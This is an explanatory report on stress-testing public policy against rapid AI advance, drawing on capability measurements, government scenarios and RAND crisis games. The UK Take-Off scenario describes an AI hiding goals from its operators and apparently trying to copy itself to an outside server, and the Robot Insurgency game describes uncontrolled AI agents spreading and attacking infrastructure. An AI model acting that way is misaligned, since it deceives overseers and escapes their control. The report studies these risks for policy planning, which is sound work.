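# How existing public policy would hold up under a sudden jump in AI capabilities

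## Capability jumps, slow policies and what a stress test is

Most public policy depends on technology changing slowly enough for officials to notice a change, decide what to do and carry it out. Legislatures debate bills for months or years, finance ministries set budgets once a year, statistical offices publish figures well after the events they count, and agencies hire staff to match last year's caseload. Since artificial intelligence (AI) began to improve quickly in the early 2020s, governments, economists and AI researchers have been asking what would happen to regulation, employment policy, welfare and security if technology changed too quickly for officials to respond in time, and which policies would break down first.

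A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger, or comes much earlier, than policymakers had planned for. Because the definition depends on the plan, steady exponential growth can be a jump for a ministry that planned for linear growth, and even a real acceleration is not a jump if the ministry prepared for it. The extreme case is take-off, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

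### Capability, diffusion and social impact

Diffusion and social impact come after a gain in capability, though people often talk as if accountants had lost their jobs as soon as a company announces that its model can do their work. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the laboratory into use by firms, people and governments. Social impact is the effect of that use on wages, tax receipts, crime or public safety. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote for policymakers, treats job losses as a separate uncertainty from adoption. An earlier edition combined the two, but the office split them in response to peer reviewers' comments, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs.

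The gap between the first two steps can be wide. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from the institute's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

A jump in capability also affects different policies at different steps. It may trouble a cybersecurity agency almost as soon as the capability exists, because one criminal group with one capable model may be enough to cause problems. An unemployment office sees no effect until employers have bought the system, reorganised around it and laid people off, which could be years later.

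### How fast capabilities have risen

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to carry out self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the human time *t*. In its simple form the curve is

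P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which P equals one half, which is where log *t* = *a*/*b*. It measures difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than the human would.

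GO-Science cites a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold rise, or seven and a half doublings, in 23 months. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached about one working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold in the two years a bill might take to become law.

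The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The same multiple is also easier to achieve at short horizons, where the rise from 4 minutes began. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

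A larger doubt is that the tasks are tidy and a computer can usually check the answers. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-made designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with AI companies' own data on AI in their research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. This evidence is a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon can do a week of anybody's job. It is less reassuring about security, where much of the work, such as finding a flaw in a program, can be checked automatically.

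Even specialists have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would grow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, up from about five. By March she was calling her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

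### AI that speeds up AI research

All of this describes progress along a trend. Take-off would be a break from that trend, and the argument for it rests on a feedback loop. AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next model, which then arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work on its successor. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and on whether a shortage of some input that AI cannot multiply, chiefly computing power for experiments, limits progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models the loop speeds up enough to fit many years of progress at the present rate into months.

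There was little direct evidence of whether AI was speeding up AI development until late 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week inquiry inside one of the leading developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot recalculate the main estimate. The company's own safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic"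 acceleration, defined as a doubling of the pace that AI could plausibly explain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

The finding greatly changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story of a take-off during 2027. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. (One way to get this figure is to raise two to the power 0.8, which gives 1.74.) All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI.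 They estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred three months later. They think events are now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That estimate relies heavily on one partly redacted study of one company, and they may well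 return to a slower forecast. Whichever way it moves next, a forecast that shifts by a year or more within a single quarter is a poor basis for an annual budget.

### What a stress test can do that a forecast cannot

Bank supervisors faced a version of this problem and developed the modern stress test. A supervisor cannot predict when the next recession will come, but wants to know whether a bank would survive it. The supervisor specifies figures for a severe recession, such as unemployment and house prices, and each bank estimates its losses under them. The supervisor then compares the bank's remaining capital with a required minimum. In the best-known early case, in spring 2009, US authorities tested the 19 largest bank holding companies this way and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The scenario turned out to be too mild on unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in 2009,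 compared with 8.9% in the "more adverse" case.

A policy stress test applies the same procedure to government, checking whether a policy still meets its aim under hypothetical but plausible conditions that are bad or unfamiliar. The tester first states the aim precisely enough to tell whether the policy has met it ("pay benefit within three weeks of a claim"), then sets the conditions and follows the policy through them step by step until some part of it fails. Stating the aim is often the hard part, because few public policies have a pass mark as clear as a capital ratio.

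A stress test examines how a policy would hold up if a given scenario occurred, so the result can be useful even if the scenario never arrives. A forecast, by contrast, is a prediction of what will probably happen, and it later turns out right or wrong. Stress tests suit what GO-Science calls deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows the outcomes or even the range of possible outcomes, and more data will not resolve the uncertainty.

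Suppose a ministry is choosing between two policies, each scored out of ten. Policy A gets 9 if AI progress stays slow and 1 if there is a jump. Policy B gets 6 either way. If *p* is the probability of slow progress, A has the higher expected score when 9*p* + (1 − *p*) > 6, or *p* > 0.625. An official who thinks *p* is 0.9 picks A, one who thinks it is 0.5 picks B, and no available evidence will make them agree. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how such "predict-then-act" planning leads to gridlock when people cannot agree on the assumptions, and to overconfidence when they agree and the future turns out otherwise. Mengesha's alternative, Robust Decision Making, tests candidate strategies against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions under which each one fails. The two officials can then settle whether a score of 1 is tolerable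 without agreeing on *p*. B is a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many futures even if it is best in none. But it scores three points lower than A whenever the jump doesn't come, and somebody has to defend that shortfall every year.

A stress test still requires a rough judgement of likelihood, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test, and a tester who picks mild ones will get reassuring results. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a concrete scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better, and asking at every step what happens next. Someone who proposes retraining displaced office workers, for instance, would have to name the jobs they will move into and explain why AI will not soon do those too. Without that detail, the proposal can look sensible by analogy with past automation. The essay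 also acknowledges that people rate easily imagined events as more likely, so the author of a vivid scenario may come to believe in it too much, and it recommends writing several scenarios to counter this.

### Five ways a policy can fail under speed

Mengesha criticizes safety policies for advanced AI for concentrating on preventing harm and neglecting the capacity to respond when prevention fails. Assessing that capacity requires a way to compare, for example, a benefits office with a cybersecurity agency. This report uses its own classification, set out below, which has no official standing.

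| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition failure | New systems or uses fall outside the rule's categories | A law on "chatbots" does not reach an agent that spends its user's money |
| Capacity failure | Cases arrive faster than a public body can handle them | Benefit claims triple and the number of caseworkers stays the same |
| Timing failure | Measuring, deciding and carrying out take longer than the change | A retraining scheme opens two years after the layoffs that prompted it |
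| Funding failure | The money shrinks just as the need for it grows | A tax on wages pays for unemployment benefit, and wages fall |
| Authority failure | No public body has the clear legal power to act | Officials learn that a model is dangerous and nobody can order its withdrawal |

The first and last of these can happen as soon as a capability exists. Funding failure normally happens only after diffusion, because tax receipts do not fall until employers change what they do. Capacity failure usually follows diffusion too, but a handful of people using AI to find software flaws could send a security agency more reports than it can handle, even with hardly any diffusion.

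Capacity failure is also the easiest to quantify. For example, an office might be able to handle 1,000 cases a week and start with no backlog. If it receives 3,000 cases a week for ten weeks, the backlog grows by 2,000 a week and reaches 20,000. Someone who applies at the end of the tenth week waits 20 weeks for a decision if the office takes cases in order. If demand then drops to 800 a week, the backlog shrinks by 200 a week and takes 100 weeks, almost two years, to clear. A year after the surge ends, 9,600 cases are still waiting.

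In general, the time to clear the backlog is the length of the surge multiplied by (surge demand − capacity) / (capacity − later demand), so it depends heavily on the small gap between capacity and later demand. If the office hires a fifth more staff once the surge is over, it can handle 1,200 cases a week and clear the backlog in 50 weeks instead of 100. Having the extra staff from the first week of the surge would save only another five weeks. If demand settles at 1,000 cases a week rather than 800, an office that has hired nobody never clears the backlog.

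## What written scenarios say about policy under rapid AI advance

To test how policies would hold up as AI advances, some governments use written scenarios, which are short accounts of the world in a future year, detailed enough for an official to work out whether a policy would still do its job. The main British set is *AI Scenarios 2030*, which GO-Science published in June 2026 for use across government. Canada has four scenarios, set out in Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026). Both governments say their scenarios are tools for testing plans, not predictions.

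### Building the UK scenarios

The British method comes from an earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials wrote in 2023. They worked quickly to have it ready for the AI Safety Summit that November, and acknowledged that they might have missed some evidence.

The scenarios are built from five critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and that nobody can predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it and how far countries cooperate. Each factor has two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2^5, or 32, possible futures.

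To narrow down the 32 futures, the team checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense. Ruling out one pair of outcomes eliminates eight futures, because the other three factors could each go either way. Thirteen futures remained, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely.

For the 2026 edition, GO-Science added a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, meaning the loss of jobs to machines. Two outcomes for each of six uncertainties would give 64 scenarios, but the team mostly kept its earlier storylines and rewrote them around new evidence. It merged two of the old scenarios and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale covers only what the team thought plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI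 substantially better than that of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good. A 5 for displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers, while a 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries have AI systems nearly as good as the best.

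The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but nearly opposite results for workers. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays steady. In Transformation Economy, AI systems push unemployment to recession levels. An employment ministry that planned around capability alone could not tell which outcome to expect.

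### Take-Off and Transformation Economy

Take-Off begins in 2029, when AI has automated AI research and the leading systems outperform human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Economic growth returns to the pace of the post-war boom while unemployment rises above recession levels. Large companies operate with very few staff. New jobs appear in manual work, in face-to-face work and wherever the law forbids automation. But only half of those who lose a job find another, and many who do have to accept lower pay. Unemployment insurance, which pays people for a limited time while they look for work, would run out for many claimants before they found a job.

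In the scenario, income also moves from workers to the owners of capital. GO-Science warns that, without economic reform, tax revenue could fall through the 2030s even as the economy grows, which would be a funding failure. Employers in many sectors also stop hiring beginners. A student who started a three-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate into that market in summer 2029, and the scenario leaves open what purpose education would then serve.

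Britain's position abroad gets worse. The US government brings the leading American companies into a public-private partnership and gets first access to their best systems. Its closest intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. Meanwhile, the leading system has picked up goals in training that it keeps hidden from its operators, and it already controls critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. British officials would face an authority failure, because they have no power over the developer and the version they can examine is months out of date.

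In this scenario, people still sign off on the most important decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. A law requiring a human to approve each decision would therefore have very little effect, even if everyone obeyed it.

Transformation Economy is a useful contrast because its AI systems are mostly safe and do roughly what their operators intend. They match an average person, not an expert, at most cognitive tasks. Two American companies hold nearly all the market. British firms automate quickly, the people they lay off spend less, and the fall in demand cancels almost all the growth AI should have brought. Much of the profit goes abroad. The government collects less tax on wages and cannot easily tax the profits that replaced them, while its welfare bill rises. There is also a capacity failure, because AI lets anybody produce legal drafts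 and financial models with little effort and institutions cannot handle the volume.

In 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted 32 members of the public, some of whom could not see how an economy would grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend.

Transformation Economy may well be harder for a finance ministry than Take-Off, even though its AI is less capable, because Take-Off at least includes an economic boom that the government could tax. The two scenarios' scores are far apart on security (4 against 1) but close on job displacement (4 against 5), so a government that relied on AI companies to make their systems safe could still end up with a welfare system it cannot pay for. But the team assumed the displacement score at the start, so the scenario shows what would follow from mass layoffs and is not evidence that they will happen.

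### Putting a policy through the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the 2030 they want and work backwards to the present, separating the steps that Britain controls from those it can only influence. In stress testing, they ask how a policy would fare in each of the five scenarios. The third exercise adds a shock, a surprise that might wreck a plan or shift the world from one scenario towards another.

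Shocks come in three types:

- A policy that officials expect to work fails. Companies and governments agree on safety checks, for example, and then find that nobody can check a general-purpose system in all its uses.
- A trend that officials expect to continue stops. The big technology companies have stayed close together so far, but one might pull ahead and the others never catch up.
- Something happens that officials did not expect at all, and it may be welcome, such as worldwide support for common safety standards.

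The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how well the health and care system could use it, govern it and keep some of the value. It then took the three scenarios with the most capable AI (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), extended them further into the future and compared what each would mean for patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. It used interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to help correct the scenarios.

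Leaving out the two slow scenarios is reasonable for a department worried about a jump in capability, but it prevents the department from seeing what drawbacks its preparations would have if the jump never came. The published account ends with the improved scenarios and does not identify any health policy that passed or failed.

For example, UK ministers promised in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* to expand the country's sovereign compute, the computing power under national control, at least twentyfold by 2030, and called this critical if Britain was to keep pace. The Government Office for Science suggests four questions for testing a policy like this in every scenario: what makes it easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who gains and who loses, and what the government should start, stop or change now.

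On the second question, a government could meet the target and still fall behind the leaders, even without any of the scenarios. A twentyfold rise over five years means doubling roughly every 14 months. GO-Science cites an estimate that the performance of the world's leading AI computing clusters has doubled every 10 months since 2020, which would multiply it by 64 over five years. If that trend holds and a government hits its target exactly on time, its capacity relative to the leaders will have fallen to less than a third of its starting level.

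These are plausible answers to the first two questions, though another team might well mark some of them differently. "Open models" are models that anyone may download and run on their own machines.

| Scenario | What affects delivery | Does the extra computing power serve its purpose in 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | UK business investment shrinks after a fall in AI share prices | Partly; a lack of computing power is not what holds back AI use |
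| Open Frontier | Conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips | Yes, if the chips arrive, because open models are nearly as good as the best |
| Augmented Growth | Demand has outgrown the electricity grid and data centres | Yes; everyone is short of computing power |
| Transformation Economy | Energy prices and planning rules slow construction | Partly; open models are about 18 months behind |
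| Take-Off | Export restrictions disrupt the chip trade | Hardly; nobody outside the US partnership can run the best models on their own machines |

Researchers and public bodies gain, but an office worker who has lost her job in Transformation Economy gets nothing directly. The government could set its target relative to the leading clusters rather than Britain's own past. It could start early on grid connections and planning permission, which cause problems in more than one scenario. It could also negotiate access to foreign models now, since in Take-Off the machines are of limited use without them.

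### Scenarios from Brussels and Ottawa

Other groups have used much the same method but made different choices. In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out five scenarios with two endings each. They range from a plateau to a take-off, and differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates. The team listed 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. The team then pruned and grouped the 512 possible combinations of answers.

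The Centre for Future Generations dropped job loss from its list of factors, reasoning that it depends largely on how autonomously AI can work. It dropped speed of uptake for a similar reason. This is a defensible way to keep the list short, but it could not have produced GO-Science's two scenarios in which AI is equally capable but has opposite effects on jobs.

The Brussels stories include government responses, some of which fail. In one of the two endings of Plateau, in which progress is slower, an American company releases an open model with built-in protections against misuse. Governments see no need to regulate, partly because open models help them run public services. In December 2027 a group of researchers removes the protections, and criminals use the result to attack retailers and local authorities. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of such models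 in 2028, but this is too late because copies are already all over the internet and nobody can recall them. This kind of failure can happen without a take-off in AI capabilities.

Even in the Centre for Future Generations' "licensed utopia", one of the happier endings, retraining does not last as the main response to job losses. Countries agree to license advanced AI and share the revenue from a 25% tax on it. Growth reaches 7% a year, but unemployment rises in places with weak labour protections, and governments that cannot keep up turn to redistributing wealth instead.

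In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two, or one) into 30 futures, then chose five. In the mildest, AI barely improves. In another, it advances quickly but stays below human level in some respects. The other three involve superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), controlled by rival powers that each have their own, by a single power that has the only one, or by nobody.

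The scenarios were deliberately weighted towards extreme futures because governments neglect them. This could lead readers to think that superintelligence is the normal case. Many of the remedies are international agreements, which Canada cannot bring about alone. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, thinks it is backwards to argue that Canada has no reason to plan for human-level AI because it will not build it. The network observes that three of the four main risks, all but loss of control, could arise before AI surpasses human intelligence.

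The Canadian and British scenarios contradict each other on public finances. In the mildest Canadian scenario, more people need retraining and income support, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that AI raises productivity, government revenue grows with it and the extra money covers the cost. In the British scenario, Transformation Economy, the gains flow abroad and revenue from taxes on wages falls. Both scenarios are internally consistent, so careful reading will not settle which is right. The answer depends on quantities that scenario writers can simply assume, such as the share of profits that stays in the country.

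### Starting from the policy

A ministry can use the UK scenarios by placing a policy in an imagined future. The AI Futures Project's method, scenario scrutiny, instead starts with the policy and builds a story around it. The group argues that many proposals for dealing with advanced AI fail this test. Apart from retraining, its main example is legal liability, meaning laws that make developers pay for harm their systems cause.

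The story is set in 2027. An American company is using its newest system in-house to do AI research 50 times faster, and does not know whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but gives up its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit has little effect on that choice, although liability might have prevented some risky product releases earlier.

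The AI Futures Project concedes that the result depends on which danger the writer has in mind. If the main worry is criminals misusing publicly sold products, the courts still function after the harm is done, and the threat of damages gives the company a good reason to be careful. The example therefore shows that liability law would do little about a race between developers, but not that it is a bad policy.

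A more persuasive example comes from the group writing out a plan of its own, in which the United States and China would agree on a pause before AI became a superhuman programmer. While drafting the story, the writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach if neither country could check on the other, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match. This is a small case, and the group is reporting on itself.

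Failing to write a story in which a policy works is much stronger evidence against the policy than succeeding is in its favour. The AI Futures Project compares a successful story to a builder's blueprint. A client should insist on seeing one, but it isn't enough reason to award the contract. A determined writer can usually adjust a story until the favoured policy works. For modest policies, the group suggests asking how much the story had to be adjusted.

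### Objections to the method, and the replies

The scenarios' dates are already a problem. Take-Off, a British scenario, starts in 2029, but Lifland and colleagues think AI could well reach the level it describes before 2028. A two-year reform begun in December 2026 would be ready just in time for Take-Off, but at least a year late on the faster forecast. The slow scenarios are also becoming outdated. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 can finish software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Recent models already complete such tasks about half the time, by METR's measure.

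GO-Science chose to describe outcomes for the end of the decade because details about particular models would soon be out of date. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat 2030 as adjustable, and say that moving the date to 2027 or 2035 only changes how likely each level of capability is. This is reasonable for working out which policies would fail, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know whether there is time to fix them.

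Neither GO-Science nor the Centre for Future Generations attaches probabilities to its scenarios, and a reader given five may start treating each as a one-in-five chance. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take every future seriously and think about the decisions that lead there. But a ministry with a limited budget needs at least a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on each. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves use a number when they argue that governments should prepare even if the chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years were only 5%. At those odds, preparation is worth its cost on average if it would prevent losses more than 20 times as large. A cheap emergency plan could easily meet that condition, but a permanent expansion of the welfare system might not.

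Another objection is that GO-Science generally assumes better AI brings wider use, which it lists among the limitations of its own work. By its figures, only about one in four UK firms used AI in early 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. None of the five scenarios covers the possibility that laws, costs or habits keep adoption low despite high capability, in which case job losses would be smaller.

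The 2023 edition included a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, and in which harms came from accidents and misuse. GO-Science merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for use. Yet the first months of a sudden jump would probably look more like the older scenario, before use caught up with capability. GO-Science encourages departments to write their own variations, so a security agency could restore the older scenario without much work.

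The UK scenarios also leave out any response by the British government. The Government Office for Science calls it implausible that ministers would do nothing before 2030, but defends the omission as a way to avoid distorting the test. If a scenario already included a retraining scheme, an official testing one would count it twice. The argument is sound for one policy at a time but works less well for a whole government. Each department tests its own plan as if the others were doing nothing, and several may be counting on the same money from the Treasury.

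In Take-Off, only British policy stands still. The United States takes control of access to its best systems, and China nationalises its AI industry. In reality, British ministers would bargain, panic or copy one another, and foreign governments would react. A single author has trouble inventing these moves fairly, especially the ones that would spoil the author's own plan. The AI Futures Project therefore also runs tabletop exercises, in which each player takes an official role and pursues that role's interests.

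## What crisis games found when players faced a sudden advance

Much of the published evidence from tabletop exercises about AI crises comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which has run its "Day After AGI" games since spring 2025 on a platform called Infinite Potential. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though there is no agreed definition. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine different crises in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of players in the hundreds.

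### A two-hour crisis meeting

The "Day After" format predates games about AI. RAND first used it to study nuclear proliferation. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a RAND version about attacks on information systems during a future conflict between Iran and the United States. The team ran that game six times in the first half of 1995, revising it along the way.

The AI games described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) each have 10 to 16 players, who do not prepare beforehand. In the national security games, they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

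An expert briefs the players on the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend one to the president. The scenario then advances, and the crisis usually gets worse, so they repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decision. Some groups also work backwards to find steps that could have prevented the crisis.

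The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that nothing else has changed unless the briefing says so. The game therefore tests how the government would respond with its present laws and staff. Notetakers record the questions players disagreed on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks (response plans written in advance) they thought somebody should have prepared. RAND's researchers chose crises because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to incidents.

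### Safety nets as the first worry

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. Some were about an economic crisis and others about how business and civil society would cope. The players came from government, business and civil society.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers so fast that it would overwhelm existing safety nets. In an ordinary recession, a bookkeeper who loses her job can claim unemployment insurance while she looks for the same job at another firm. If AI has taken over bookkeeping, no other firm is hiring for that job. Every bookkeeper would claim at about the same time, which could leave unemployment offices with more claims than they can process, as happened in the United States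 in 2020. Most would still be looking for work when their payments stopped.

The synthesis concludes that disruption of this kind could outpace every tool the government now has. Players were preparing for a period in which the economy, control over the technology and public acceptance of institutions might all fail. Losing that acceptance would make the other problems harder to solve, since a government needs public cooperation to ration benefits or raise an emergency tax.

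The players' agreement that safety nets would fail early is limited evidence. It is the judgement of at most several hundred informed people after a short discussion, and the games involved no real claims or shortages of money. RAND built the games around AI that causes profound economic disruption, so players did not have to decide whether mass layoffs would happen. Their judgement matches the British scenarios but does not independently confirm them, because in both cases the writers assumed the layoffs.

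Players also recommended what to prepare, and a companion study covers preparations that do not depend on governments. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combined observations from five RAND games with interviews and a literature review. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, and they looked for steps that companies, unions, charities and professional bodies could take under existing law. Employers could plan how to move staff into other work. Insurers, investors and large purchasers could insist on safety checks before doing business with an AI developer. Community organisations could strengthen local resilience and give people credible information about what AI is doing.

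Some of this advice would cost little to follow and would be useful even if no jump came. Small firms, for example, could keep an inventory of where they use AI, put a named executive in charge and write down how a person can override the system. The advice on retraining is much weaker. It leaves open the AI Futures Project's question about which jobs displaced workers would move into, and an employer that is laying people off to save money has little reason to pay for retraining.

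### A race between states

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks Washington for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

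The players' first problem was that they could not tell whether either claim was true. The Chinese timetable depended on assumptions about what the technology could do, and the American company clearly stood to gain from being believed. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, and to have a framework for dealing with AI companies before one asked for help. They also discussed what help to give, including capital, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data.

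Players' recommendations depended on what they expected from being first. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. How much time players thought they had to act depended on how they each defined AGI.

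The players did not agree on what counted as AGI, so an emergency plan that began "when a company achieves AGI" would already have applied according to some of them but not others. A plan tied to something observable, such as an AI system completing a specified set of tasks under government supervision, would at least have given them a common starting point, though they would still have disagreed about China.

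### An attack with no known author

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

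Most of the first turn went on the question of who had done it, because each answer called for a different response.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| AI agents out of control | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | Necessary partner |

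A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players partly dealt with this problem by looking for measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are small examples of robust policies, but even they required information the players did not have. Players did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would have depended on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing, and on AI companies for people who could interpret it. Players also could not estimate how their emergency measures would affect the economy.

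All four groups wanted to switch off dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. The government would need cooperation from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of which are abroad. Two groups discussed requiring shutdown switches in advance, but were concerned about security and civil rights. Smith and colleagues record more doubt about whether a shutdown was practical than about whether it was legal.

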